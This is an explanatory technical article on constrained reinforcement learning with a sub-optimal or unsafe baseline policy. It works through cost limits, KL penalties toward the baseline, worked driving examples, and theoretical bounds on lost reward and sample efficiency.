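# Reinforcement learning with a sub-optimal and unsafe baseline policy: when imitation speeds learning up and when it holds it back

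## Background: learning under a safety limit with an imperfect teacher

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts toward the actions that earned more. An agent that starts from nothing needs many trials, and some of them do damage. Engineers therefore often give it an existing policy, called the baseline, to imitate while it learns. The baseline may be mediocre at the task, unsafe, or both, so the engineers have to decide how much of it the agent should copy.

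The project page for *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Policies* illustrates the problem with two driving instructors, a former racer who drives aggressively and a former school bus driver who drives very cautiously. A pupil who copies the racer becomes dangerous, and one who copies the bus driver becomes slow. A sensible pupil would instead learn how to hold a line through a bend from the racer and how much room to leave from the bus driver. A learning algorithm has to be similarly selective, usually without labels showing which habits are good or bad.

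### Return, cost and the limit

A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, or state. At step t the agent is in state s_t, draws an action a_t from the policy and receives a reward R(s_t, a_t). The return is the total reward the agent can expect from following the policy:

J_R(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t R(s_t, a_t) ]

Here E is the average over all the ways an episode might unfold under π, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count less. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward now.

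Safety has its own tally. Each step also carries a cost C(s_t, a_t), typically zero unless something unsafe happens, and the expected total is

J_C(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t C(s_t, a_t) ]

The designer chooses a cost limit h_C, and the problem becomes:

maximise J_R(π) over all policies π for which J_C(π) ≤ h_C

A task in this form is a constrained Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposed it as the standard formalism for safe exploration, and *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) still starts from this formalism. The limit can also apply to events other than crashes. In a car-racing game from *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies* (Yang, Rosca and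 colleagues, 2021), the agent could brake at most five times, to encourage a smooth ride.

The limit applies to the average cost per episode, so a single episode can exceed it. A policy with a cost of 0 in nine episodes and 40 in the tenth averages 4, which satisfies a limit of 5. Ray and colleagues list stricter versions, such as a cap on the probability that an episode's total cost is too high, or on the average cost of the worst episodes.

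Subtracting a penalty for unsafe behaviour from the reward may not prevent that behaviour if the penalty is too small. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. Suppose a trip pays 10, a reckless car completes three trips a day with one collision, and a careful car completes two with none. With a fine of 5, the reckless car earns 25 a day and the careful car earns 20. Careful driving earns more only if the fine is above 10, and the designer rarely knows that figure before training. With a constraint, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate and the training procedure finds the fine.

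That adjustable fine is the cost multiplier, λ. Training maximises J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − h_C), raising λ while the policy breaks the limit and lowering it when the policy's cost is below the limit. This is the Lagrangian method, the standard approach in the field. *ProSh* (2025) points out that it tends toward a safe policy but doesn't formally guarantee safety, either during training or for the final policy.

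### How far a policy has moved from its baseline

To pull a policy toward a baseline, π_B, an algorithm needs a measure of the distance between them. The usual choice is the KL divergence, which in a single state is

KL(π ‖ π_B) = Σ_a π(a) ln( π(a) / π_B(a) )

A driver approaching a junction can brake or keep speed. The baseline policy π_B brakes with probability 0.9, and the learner's policy π brakes with probability 0.5. Then KL(π ‖ π_B) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Swapping the two policies gives KL(π_B ‖ π) ≈ 0.37 nats. If the policies are identical, the divergence is zero in either order.

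The order of the two policies in the KL divergence matters far more when the baseline almost always chooses the same action. If the baseline brakes with probability 0.99, KL(π ‖ π_B) rises to 1.61 and KL(π_B ‖ π) only to 0.64. If it always brakes, the first is infinite and the second is ln 2, about 0.69. KL(π ‖ π_B) therefore penalizes the learner heavily for doing what the baseline almost never does. That is reasonable if the baseline's strong preference is justified, but a policy cloned from demonstrations can strongly prefer the wrong action in states the demonstrator never reached.

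Yang, Rosca and colleagues add this divergence up along the episode in the same way as reward and cost:

J_D(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t KL(π(s_t) ‖ π_B(s_t)) ]

### Low return and excess cost are separate defects

A baseline is sub-optimal if it earns less return than the best policy within the cost limit. It is constraint-violating if its cost exceeds that limit, and a baseline can have either problem without the other.

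| | Cost within the limit | Cost above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Return at least as high as the best safe policy's** | A local taxi driver who takes the quickest route and keeps a safe distance | The former racing driver, who arrives first by tailgating and cutting corners |
| **Return lower than the best safe policy's** | The former school-bus driver, who crawls along empty roads | A lost visitor, used to driving on the other side of the road, who drifts into oncoming traffic |

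The racing driver may get a higher return than any policy within the limit could. A learner that gets a lower return than such a baseline has not necessarily failed, because the gap may be due to the limit alone.

An unsafe baseline can also help a learner become safe. In a simulated grid of traffic lights, Yang, Rosca and colleagues used a baseline that broke the cost limit, and found that staying close to it still helped the learner get within the limit sooner. The violation was mild because they had chosen a baseline whose cost was near the limit, but the same reasoning applies to worse teachers. A driver who speeds can still show a beginner how to steer, signal and stop at red lights, and a beginner without these skills will hit things at any speed.

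A baseline policy can also be defective in only part of a task. Kadkol and Wong (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, built a baseline from eight sub-skills for a small grid world, where the agent must find a key, unlock a door, put the key down and pick up a box in the next room. They then replaced one or two of the sub-skills with random actions. Agents that learned with this damaged advice still learned faster than agents with no advice. The task has no cost limit, so the result applies to baselines with low return, not to unsafe ones.

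Safety alone, on the other hand, does not make a baseline useful. A car that never leaves the garage satisfies every limit on collisions.

### Where baselines come from

Many baselines are trained to imitate recordings of a person doing the task. Supervised learning (fitting a model to labelled examples) produces a policy that predicts the person's action in each state. Kadkol and Wong call sub-optimality "a standing property of demonstration data", because even experts have near-misses, make mistakes in execution and behave inconsistently.

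The baseline can also come from hand-written rules or from controllers that plan with an approximate model of the physics. *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Affinita, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds agents from earlier training runs and policies from related tasks. These often carry over assumptions from their old setting, including an old cost limit. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) trains a guide in a controlled environment on the cost signal alone, before anyone has specified the task, so the guide learns to behave safely but learns nothing about the later agent's task.

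Baselines can also come from models pretrained on broad collections of text or robot recordings. Kadkol and Wong had a language model write a baseline policy as a short program of rules, based on a description of the task. This took a few queries and no interaction with the environment, but some of the resulting policies walked in circles or alternated between two actions.

### Five ways to use one

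The simplest approach is to start from the baseline and continue with ordinary reinforcement learning. *XQCfD* (2026) describes this kind of fine-tuning as the practical route to sample efficiency in hard domains such as real-world robotics. With this approach, the learner can move freely away from the baseline, which helps if the baseline is poor but hurts if further training erases useful behavior. Yang, Rosca and colleagues also point out that if the baseline nearly always picks the same action, the agent may not explore at all. To avoid this, Kadkol and Wong estimate the return a clone of the baseline would get from each situation, then give every action in that situation the same initial value. The agent therefore begins with an estimate of which situations are promising, but no preference among actions.

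With a penalty, the baseline influences the learner throughout training. The objective becomes J_R(π) − β J_D(π), where the pull weight β sets how strongly the penalty discourages departures from the baseline. At β = 0 this is ordinary reinforcement learning, and at a very large β it is close to pure imitation. Designers either hold β fixed or reduce it on a schedule. Affinita and colleagues, who use a related imitation term, warn that imitating a mediocre expert can hold the learner back, and they set the term's weight separately for each benchmark.

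A cap limits the policy's distance from the baseline instead of penalizing it, requiring J_D(π) ≤ h_D, where h_D is the distance limit. The policy can pursue reward within this limit without a distance penalty, but no amount of reward justifies exceeding it. The limit could exclude every safe policy, so the SPACE algorithm of Yang, Rosca and colleagues raises h_D during training.

The baseline can also take over from the learner. In *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a guide policy controls the first steps of each episode to bring the learner to useful states. The learner controls the rest, and the guide's portion shrinks as results improve. Wendl and colleagues use takeover for safety, with a conservative baseline stepping in once the cost so far plus a pessimistic forecast of future cost reaches the limit. With takeover, we need to distinguish the behaviour policy, which acts while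 data are collected, from the target policy, which is being trained for later use.

Finally, the learner can also train on the baseline's experience. It doesn't have to imitate the baseline, because the data include the outcome of each action, and it can learn from these that an action was a mistake. In *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026), a driving teacher intervenes mainly in safety-critical states, and every training batch mixes the teacher's data with the student's. The teacher's share depends on how often it has been intervening, so most of the data come from the student later in training.

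Real systems often combine several of these. For example, Yang, Simão and colleagues both let their guide take over early in training and penalise the student for departing from it.

Most of these ideas are decades old. Pomerleau (1990), in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, used imitation alone to train a network called ALVINN, which learned to steer a modified van after watching a human driver for under five minutes. Lin (1991), in *Programming Robots Using Reinforcement Learning and Teaching*, combined teaching with trial and error to shorten learning and reduce its hazards. Lin (1992), in *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, replayed a teacher's recorded lessons as if they were the agent's own experience. The teacher did not have to be optimal, because the agent judged the demonstrated actions by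 their results. Schaal (1996), in *Learning From Demonstration*, reported that a 30-second human demonstration cut the number of trials a robot arm needed to learn pole balancing from about 10–20 to one. In the same paper, copying the demonstrator's policy gave an agent a much better start at swinging a simulated pendulum upright, but it took as long to learn to balance the pendulum as an agent without a demonstration. The large gain came from using the demonstration to learn a model of the pendulum's physics and then practising in that model.

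### Safe during training or safe afterwards

A trained policy can satisfy the cost limit even if training violated it thousands of times. Those violations hardly matter in a simulator, but they are dangerous on a public road. Wendl and colleagues therefore require J_C(π_n) ≤ h_C for the policy π_n deployed in every training episode n, and accept low return during training. The behaviour policy causes the violations during training, so a safe baseline can prevent them by taking over, even while the target policy is still poor.

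Ray and colleagues measured how much safety during training can differ from the safety of the final policy. They ran PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, with and without a cost multiplier on 18 simulated robot tasks. At the end of training, the version with the multiplier still exceeded the cost limit, but its excess was 2.6% of plain PPO's. Its cost per step over the whole of training was 24.5% of plain PPO's. That second figure includes cost within the permitted limit, but the final policy's near-perfect score does not reflect any of the cost incurred during training. The multiplier also reduced return to 24% of plain PPO's.

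An average over training has a limitation too, because it gives a hundred isolated unsafe steps the same score as a hundred consecutive ones. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) proposes a measure based on the longest runs of consecutive unsafe steps.

Learning speed also needs two measures. The first is sample efficiency, the number of environment steps the agent needs to reach a given performance. Yang, Simão and colleagues split this into time to safety, the number of steps before the policy's cost falls to the limit, and time to optimum, the number before its return reaches the optimum. The second measure is the number of violations during training. Lin reasoned that a faster learner is likely to suffer less damage, and with a harmless baseline this should generally hold. With a reckless baseline, the agent can learn faster and still commit more violations.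 For example, an agent that learns alone for 100,000 steps, with one violation per 1,000, incurs 100 violations. If copying the racing driver cuts training to 40,000 steps but raises the rate to one per 100, the agent learns two and a half times as fast but incurs 400 violations.

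## How the pull toward the baseline changes the policy that is learned

A penalty for leaving the baseline changes which policy scores best, as well as how fast the agent learns. Even with unlimited training, the agent therefore learns a different policy than it would without the penalty. For a single decision, the policy that scores best under the penalty has an exact formula, and a small example shows most of its consequences.

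A driver is stuck behind a tractor on a winding road and has three options:

| Action | Reward | Cost | Baseline probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake on the blind bend | 1.0 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Wait for the straight, then overtake | 0.8 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Follow the tractor all the way | 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 |

The cost limit is 0.1, so the driver may overtake blind at most one time in ten. The baseline, which is similar to the former racing driver, does so seven times in ten. Its average reward is 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.82.

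### The policy that the penalty favours

Leave the cost limit aside for now. In a single state, the penalised objective is

Σ_a π(a) r(a) − β Σ_a π(a) ln( π(a) / π_B(a) )

Since r(a) equals β ln exp(r(a)/β), the two sums merge into one:

−β Σ_a π(a) ln( π(a) / [π_B(a) exp(r(a)/β)] )

The bracketed terms would form a probability distribution if they added up to 1. Dividing them by their sum, Z = Σ_a π_B(a) exp(r(a)/β), gives a policy:

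π_β(a) = π_B(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z

The objective is now β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π_β). The term β ln Z doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π_β, so π_β is the unique best policy. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) contains this proof, but the result is much older. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) traces it through control theory in the 2000s to the language-model researchers who largely rediscovered it.

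At β = 1 the three weights in the example are 0.7e^1.0 ≈ 1.90, 0.1e^0.8 ≈ 0.22 and 0.2e^0.2 ≈ 0.24, which add up to 2.37. The learner therefore overtakes blind with probability 0.80, up from 0.70 in the baseline. Reward and imitation both favour overtaking blind, so the pull toward the baseline does not make the learner safer here. Waiting for the straight earns nearly as much reward, but its probability falls from 0.10 to 0.094. An action gains probability only if its reward exceeds β ln Z, which is 0.86 here, and overtaking blind makes that threshold high.

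In a task with many steps, an action value replaces the reward in the exponent. The action value is the reward now plus the best penalised return from then on. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives this version for text generation. The value of a state becomes β ln Z, with action values in place of rewards inside Z, so the pull also affects how the learner judges the states its actions lead to. Being stuck behind the tractor is worth 0.97 at β = 0.1, 0.86 at β = 1 and 0.82 at β = 10. The last figure is almost exactly what the baseline earns, because under a strong pull the learner values a state as if the baseline will be driving from there on.

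### What the formula can and cannot change

The formula multiplies each baseline probability by a positive number, so an action that the baseline never takes keeps a probability of zero, whatever its reward. Suppose the baseline never waits for the straight and follows the tractor 30% of the time instead. The learner's best policy within the limit is then to overtake blind one time in ten and otherwise follow, for a reward of 0.28. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) therefore gives no guarantees about actions that the baseline never takes.

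Neural-network policies rarely give an action a probability of exactly zero, but a tiny probability causes much the same problem. If the baseline waits one time in a million and follows one time in five, β has to fall to about 0.05 before the learner is as likely to wait as to follow.

The formula can't remove an action either. Following the tractor keeps some probability at every β above zero, however poor its reward.

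Two actions with equal rewards keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the baseline. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, count this as a merit, since training of this kind does not push a language model to drop one of two equally correct kinds of answer. It is less clearly a merit when the baseline is imperfect, because the learned policy keeps the baseline's arbitrary habits along with its useful variety.

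As β grows, every multiplier approaches 1, so the policy approaches the baseline. At β = 10 the learner's probabilities are 0.71, 0.10 and 0.19, close to the baseline's.

### Adding the cost limit

With a cost multiplier, each action's reward becomes r(a) − λc(a), and the same derivation gives

π_{β,λ}(a) = π_B(a) exp( (r(a) − λc(a)) / β ) / Z_λ

where Z_λ again makes the probabilities add up to 1. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, derived this form for language models that have to meet safety constraints. They assume that some policy satisfies the constraints with room to spare. The assumption matters: if the baseline always overtook on the blind bend, no price could make the learner stop, because the other actions would have zero probability.

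The best safe policy without any pull overtakes blind exactly one time in ten and otherwise waits, for a reward of 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82. The matching price is λ = 0.2, which makes the two actions equally attractive. With a pull, the results are as follows:

| Pull weight β | Overtake blind | Wait | Follow | Reward | Cost multiplier λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no pull) | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
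| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.896 | 0.004 | 0.817 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 31 |

The constraint makes the policy in every row safe, because λ rises until the policy meets the limit. The pull toward the baseline then lowers reward by a surprising amount. The baseline and the best safe policy both earn 0.82, yet a learner pulled from the best safe policy toward the baseline at β = 1 earns 0.54. Nearly all the baseline's reward came from the action that the limit forbids nine times in ten. When the constraint makes that action less likely, the probability it loses goes to the two safe actions, and the baseline's preference between them largely determines the split. The baseline follows the tractor twice as often as it waits. At β = 1 the reward difference multiplies the odds of waiting rather than following by only e^0.6 ≈ 1.8, which isn't enough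 to reverse that preference.

The rise in λ has a simple explanation too. Comparing blind overtaking with waiting in the formula gives

λ = 0.2 + β ln( 7π(wait) / π(overtake blind) )

The first 0.2 of λ offsets the extra reward from overtaking blind. The rest overcomes the pull toward the baseline, which overtakes blind seven times as often as it waits. If a designer set the fine without allowing for this pull, keeping λ at 0.2 with β = 1, the driver would overtake blind 77% of the time.

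In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) call λ a "shadow price", the amount by which the best attainable objective improves per unit of extra permitted cost. With a pull toward the baseline, that objective includes the distance penalty, so λ = 3.6 doesn't mean that safety reduces reward by 3.6 units. Raising the limit from 0.10 to 0.11 at β = 1 would improve the penalised objective by about 0.036, but only 0.005 of that would be reward, and the rest would come from a smaller penalty for disagreeing with the baseline.

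An advantage of the pull is that it makes the learned policy much less sensitive to errors in λ. Chittepu and colleagues show that as λ rises, expected cost falls at a rate equal to the variance of the cost divided by β. Without a pull, the driver always overtakes blind when λ is slightly below 0.2 and never does when it is slightly above. Setting λ too low by 0.1 therefore raises the probability of blind overtaking from 0.10 to 1. The same error raises it to 0.23 at β = 0.1, and only to 0.11 at β = 1.

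This steady relationship also makes the right λ fairly easy to find. Huang and colleagues calculate it from a stored set of sampled answers before they train the language model, so they need only one training run and don't have to alternate between updating the policy and updating λ. Latham and Moharrami give an upper bound for the search: the difference between the best penalised score with no cost limit and the penalised score of any policy strictly within the limit, divided by how far that policy is below the limit. If that policy is a driver who never overtakes blind, the bound is about 16 at β = 1, which is well above the true λ of 3.6 but still gives the search a finite range.

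All of this assumes the costs are known. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the same steady relationship for an agent that acts over many steps, but only for the cost its model predicts at the next step, with the history held fixed. If the model does not predict a danger several steps away, raising λ may not reduce that danger.

### A bound on the lost reward

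The loss has a ceiling that doesn't require solving for the pulled policy at all. Let π* be the best policy within the cost limit when there is no pull, and π_β,λ the best one with it. The pulled policy has the highest penalised score of all the policies within the limit, and π* is one of them, so

J_R(π*) − J_R(π_β,λ) ≤ β[ KL(π* ‖ π_B) − KL(π_β,λ ‖ π_B) ] ≤ β KL(π* ‖ π_B)

The last step drops a term that can't be negative. The argument also applies to episodes with many steps if J_D, the divergence summed along the episode, replaces the single KL term.

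In the example, KL(π* ‖ π_B) = 0.1 ln(0.1/0.7) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 1.78 nats. At β = 0.1 the simple bound is 0.18 and the actual loss is 0.0027. At β = 1 the bound is 1.78 and the actual loss is 0.28. The rewards span only 0.8, so the second bound is useless, and the simple bound is better for describing weak pulls than for estimating the loss under strong ones. The middle expression is much tighter when β is small. At β = 0.1 it gives 0.0031, close to the actual loss of 0.0027.

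The ceiling rises slowly as the best safe behaviour becomes less probable under the baseline. If the baseline is ten times less likely to wait for the straight, the ceiling rises by about 2.1 nats. A baseline with low reward but a wide spread of actions can therefore have a lower ceiling than a skilled one that almost never does the right safe thing. In long tasks the total divergence can be large, since even a modest divergence at each step adds up over a thousand steps.

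A good penalised score also does not guarantee a good reward. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) points out that, when an algorithm chooses repeatedly among a fixed set of actions, its shortfall on the penalised objective may grow very slowly while its shortfall on the reward alone grows much faster than the best achievable rate.

### Why a fixed pull falls short of the optimum

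The bound is an upper limit on the loss. *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that under certain conditions the loss is never zero. In offline reinforcement learning, the paper's setting, an agent learns from recorded data without acting. One network, the critic, estimates the value of actions. A second, the actor, is trained to choose actions with high estimated values and is penalized for departing from the recorded ones.

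The main theorem covers a squared-error penalty and an actor that picks one action in each state. At the ideal policy, the value estimate is at its peak, so its slope is zero. The imitation penalty's slope is not zero there, because the recorded action is assumed to differ from the ideal one, so training moves the policy away from the ideal and toward the recorded action. The proof requires a smooth value function with a single best action, a pull that never reaches zero, and training that converges.

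For a KL penalty, the theorem follows from the closed form. If the baseline gives any probability to an inferior action, the learner does too, so its average value is strictly below the maximum.

In one of the paper's experiments, actions are points on a plane, the best action is (0, 0), and the 10,000 recorded actions scatter around (2, 2). Squared-error, KL and likelihood-based penalties all left the learned policy between these two points. For a squared-error penalty with weight β, a simple calculation puts each coordinate at 2β/(1 + β), which is halfway when β = 1.

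A strictly sub-optimal policy can still be only negligibly worse than the optimal one, as the loss of 0.003 at β = 0.1 shows. The theorem's squared-error proof also leaves gaps because it assumes each state has only one recorded action. If half the demonstrators swerve left around an obstacle and half swerve right, the penalty pulls toward the average, which is straight ahead. If the average of poor actions happens to be the best action, there is no loss.

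The theorem also leaves out cost limits, which change what counts as inferior. Overtaking blind earns more reward than waiting, but the best safe policy uses both. If the baseline overtook blind 70% of the time and waited the other 30%, the limit would fix the probability of overtaking blind at 0.10, the remaining 0.90 would go to waiting, and the pull would not reduce reward at any β. In the example, the lost reward comes entirely from following the tractor.

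The KL theorem also depends partly on the choice of the KL divergence. Latham and Moharrami show that with another measure, Pearson's divergence, the learned policy can give a poor action a probability of exactly zero. The penalty is then the squared difference between the ratio π(a)/π_B(a) and 1, averaged over the baseline's actions. With this penalty in the tractor example, the learner stops following the tractor altogether once β is below about 0.033, and earns the full 0.82 even though the penalty still applies.

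*Proximal Action Replacement* keeps the penalty but changes its target. Halfway through training, the algorithm starts comparing the recorded action with the action chosen by a slowly updated copy of the actor. The actor imitates the copy's action instead if that action lies closer to the direction in which the critic's value estimate increases. Because a critic can greatly overestimate the value of actions that are missing from the data, the algorithm gives a replacement less weight when its estimated value is unusual for that state. Once most targets come from the actor's own recent past, the penalty does less to keep the policy close to the data and more to limit how fast the policy can change.

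The paper tests the method on fifteen simulated datasets. Nine are of locomotion (three robots, each with three qualities of recorded data), four are of maze navigation, and two are of kitchen tasks for a robot arm. Scores are scaled so that 100 is roughly expert level. On the locomotion data, the method raised the average score of TD3+BC, a simple algorithm with a squared-error pull, from 75.3 to 87.7. About 86% of that gain came from one robot, a one-legged hopper, whose score on one dataset rose from 60.9 to 101.4. On data of the same quality, a running robot's score rose from 44.6 to 45.4. The average for TD3+BC rose from 0.2 to only 2.0 in the mazes, and from 0 to 20 in the kitchen. Across the four algorithms tested on locomotion, the average gain was 7.5 points on the data with the most poor actions and 4.4 on the data with the fewest, as the theorem predicts.

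Discarding the recorded actions that conflicted with the critic, without replacing them, reached only 78.7. Replacing them without the protective weighting scored 74.3, slightly worse than leaving them unchanged. So the ceiling seems real, but exceeding it depends on how reliable the critic is. The experiments don't include the obvious alternative of fading out the ordinary pull over the second half of training. They also don't measure safety, and an actor that departs from its data to follow a reward estimate could easily depart from safe habits.

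### Letting the pull fade

The theorem assumes that the pull toward the baseline never vanishes, but β does not have to stay fixed. The bound on lost reward is proportional to β, so the loss goes to zero as β does. In the example, reducing β from 1 to 0.1 reduces the loss from 0.28 to 0.003.

The reply requires KL(π* ‖ π_B) to be finite, so the baseline must give some probability to every action that the best safe policy uses. For the baseline that never waits for the straight, the bound is infinite at every β, and applying the pull as a penalty that gradually fades out leads to a reward of 0.28. Switching the pull off completely allows new actions, but the learner then has to discover them without help from the baseline.

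The learner must also reach the best policy for each value of β. *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems* (2024) has a result of this kind for a somewhat different scheme, which blends a learned policy with a safer one derived from an imperfect model. The weight on the safer policy goes to zero and its bias disappears, provided that the learned policy converges to the unique optimum. This condition is crucial because removing the baseline's influence won't improve a learned policy that has converged to a mediocre solution.

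Real training also stops after a finite time, and a weaker pull makes it less stable. On a pen-handling task in *ANCHOR* (2026), training with a strong fixed imitation weight was more stable than with the paper's own, more flexible method, but ended with a lower success rate. *ANCHOR* describes this as a trade-off between keeping old skills and adapting, and does not conclude that a stronger pull is always worse.

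With a cost limit, λ must also adjust as quickly as β changes. For the reckless baseline, a slow λ is fairly harmless. The right λ falls from 3.6 to 0.61 as β drops from 1 to 0.1, so a λ that lags behind is too high and only makes the learner overcautious, with a reward of about 0.80. With a cautious baseline, a slow λ is unsafe. Suppose the baseline overtakes blind 2% of the time, waits 10% and follows 88%. At β = 1, the learner overtakes blind only 4% of the time and needs no penalty. If β then drops to 0.1 while λ is still zero, the learner overtakes blind 59% of the time, because the pull toward the baseline had been keeping it safe. In this case, λ has to rise before β drops.

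## How the pull can reduce the data needed

Pulling an agent toward an imperfect baseline usually lowers its final reward somewhat, but the agent may need much less experience. The reduction in experience can be enormous when reward is rare.

### Twenty right moves

Suppose a task takes 20 steps, each with two possible actions, only one of which is right. The agent receives a reward of 1 if all 20 actions are right and 0 otherwise. An agent that chooses at random succeeds with probability 0.5^20, or once in 1,048,576 attempts. An agent that follows a baseline which picks the right action 90% of the time succeeds with probability 0.9^20 ≈ 0.12, or about once in eight attempts. Before its first success, the agent has almost nothing to learn from, because every failure earns the same reward of zero. Following the baseline shortens the average wait for that success by a factor of about 127,000.

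Even a poor baseline can reduce the data needed. One that chooses the right action 60% of the time succeeds only once in about 27,000 attempts, but that is still 38 times as often as random choice.

Now suppose the baseline is right 90% of the time at 19 of the steps and never takes the right action at the remaining one. It never succeeds, and training with a KL penalty can't fix this, because the penalised policy can't use an action that the baseline never takes. Choosing every action at random would succeed about once in a million attempts. If the agent instead acts at random on 10% of steps and follows the baseline on the rest, it succeeds about once in 350 attempts.

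Random choice is a weak comparison, though. If the agent can see at once that an action was wrong, it can solve the task one step at a time. Each failure reveals one right action, so the agent succeeds within 21 attempts. The factor of 127,000 is the saving over random choice. The theorems below mostly compare the baseline with systematic exploration, and they give much smaller savings.

### Coverage of the optimal policy

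What the crippled baseline lacks is coverage. Let d_h^π(s, a) be the probability that policy π is in state s and takes action a at step h. Xie, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Finetuning*, measure how well a baseline covers an optimal policy π* by the largest ratio between the two:

C* = max over h, s, a of d_h^π*(s, a) / d_h^π_B(s, a)

If C* is 10, everything the optimal policy does appears in the baseline's data at least a tenth as often, so a low C* means good coverage. In the 20-step task, the ratio is largest at the last step, where it equals 1/0.9^20 ≈ 8.2, the average number of attempts per success. If the baseline never takes an action that the optimal policy needs, C* is infinite.

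A baseline's return is not a reliable guide to how well it covers the optimal policy. The 90% baseline covers the optimal policy well but earns only 0.12 out of a possible 1. In the tractor example, the version of the reckless driver who never waits for the straight earns 0.76, close to the best safe policy's 0.82. But the best safe policy waits nine times in ten, so this driver's C* is infinite.

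### When a baseline helps and when it provably doesn't

Xie and colleagues count the episodes that a learner needs to find a policy within ε of the ordinary optimum, with no penalty in the objective. The task has S states, A actions and H steps. One option is to run the baseline unchanged, store the data, and compute a policy from them using deliberately low value estimates for anything the data seldom show. For small ε this takes

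Õ(H³SC*/ε²) episodes,

where Õ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The other option is to ignore the baseline and explore systematically, which takes Õ(H³SA/ε²). The baseline is therefore the better source of data when C* is below the number of actions.

In the worst case, combining exploration with the baseline does no better than the better of the two alone. Xie and colleagues prove that every algorithm, including those that combine them, needs at least on the order of H³S·min{C*, A}/ε² episodes on some task. In their hard tasks, the baseline chooses at random from a shortlist that contains the best action. A shortlist of 5 actions out of 100 cuts the data needed by a factor of about 20, but the learner still has to test all five.

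The 90% baseline is on the wrong side of this threshold, with C* = 8.2 and only two actions. It still helps in the 20-step task, where it first succeeds after about 8 attempts on average, compared with about 11 for the systematic explorer. But on the hardest tasks with the same C* and A, it gives no real advantage over exploring well.

A mixture does help if the baseline is good for only part of the episode. Suppose it covers the optimal policy up to step h*, with coefficient C, but has no guarantee afterwards. The learner can follow the baseline to step h*, explore from there, and then use the baseline's data to learn how to act in the early steps. This takes Õ((H²h*SC + (H − h*)³SAC²)/ε²) episodes. With 20 steps, a baseline that is good for 18 of them, ten actions and C = 2, this is about a fifth as many episodes as systematic exploration from scratch needs, ignoring constants. The advantage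 disappears if the uncovered stretch is long.

There is no KL penalty anywhere in these results. The saving comes entirely from the situations that the baseline visits.

### How demonstrations enter the bound

*Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) adds the pull. The learner starts with N recorded episodes from an expert whose return is within ε_E of the optimum. It clones the expert by counting: if the recordings contain n(s) visits to a state, and the expert took action a on n(s, a) of them, the clone takes that action with probability

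π_B(a | s) = (n(s, a) + 1) / (n(s) + A)

Eight flawless demonstrations of the 20-step task give (8 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 90%, the same as the baseline. Adding 1 also gives every action a nonzero probability, so the clone can't have the fatal gap described above.

The learner then practises online with a penalty for leaving the clone. If its policy π ends up within ε_RL of the best penalised score,

J_R(π*) − J_R(π) ≤ ε_E + ε_RL + β KL(π_E ‖ π_B)

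where π_E is the expert and the divergence is the total over the episode. This is the earlier bound on lost reward with the expert as the point of comparison.

More demonstrations bring the clone closer to the expert. In the 20-step task the divergence is 2.1 nats after 8 demonstrations and 0.2 after 98, roughly 20/N. A smaller divergence lets the designer use a larger β for the same final error. A larger β in turn makes the penalised problem quicker to solve, in Õ(H⁵S²A/(βε)) episodes. Putting the two together gives

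Õ(H⁶S³A²/(Nε²)) online episodes,

so twice as many demonstrations halve the practice needed. The target is the ordinary optimum, which makes this a real saving and not an easier exam.

The guarantee assumes a nearly optimal expert. If the expert's return is 0.2 below the optimum, the bound never falls below 0.2, however long the learner practises. But the argument works for a baseline from any source, as *Demonstration-Regularized RL* notes, if the baseline's divergence from some near-optimal policy is small enough.

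However, the demonstration bound is lower than the H³SA/ε² bound for systematic exploration only if N exceeds H³S²A. With ten steps, ten states and two actions, that is 200,000 demonstrations, whereas Schaal's robot arm needed only one. The theorem establishes that demonstrations reduce online practice and at what rate, but its bound is far too loose to predict how many demonstrations a real system needs.

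### Fast rates toward a moving target

Without a penalty, the number of samples needed to reach an error of ε grows as 1/ε², so halving the error takes about four times as much data. Several theorems from 2026 show that, with a penalty, the number can grow at a "fast rate" of only 1/ε, so halving the error takes twice as much.

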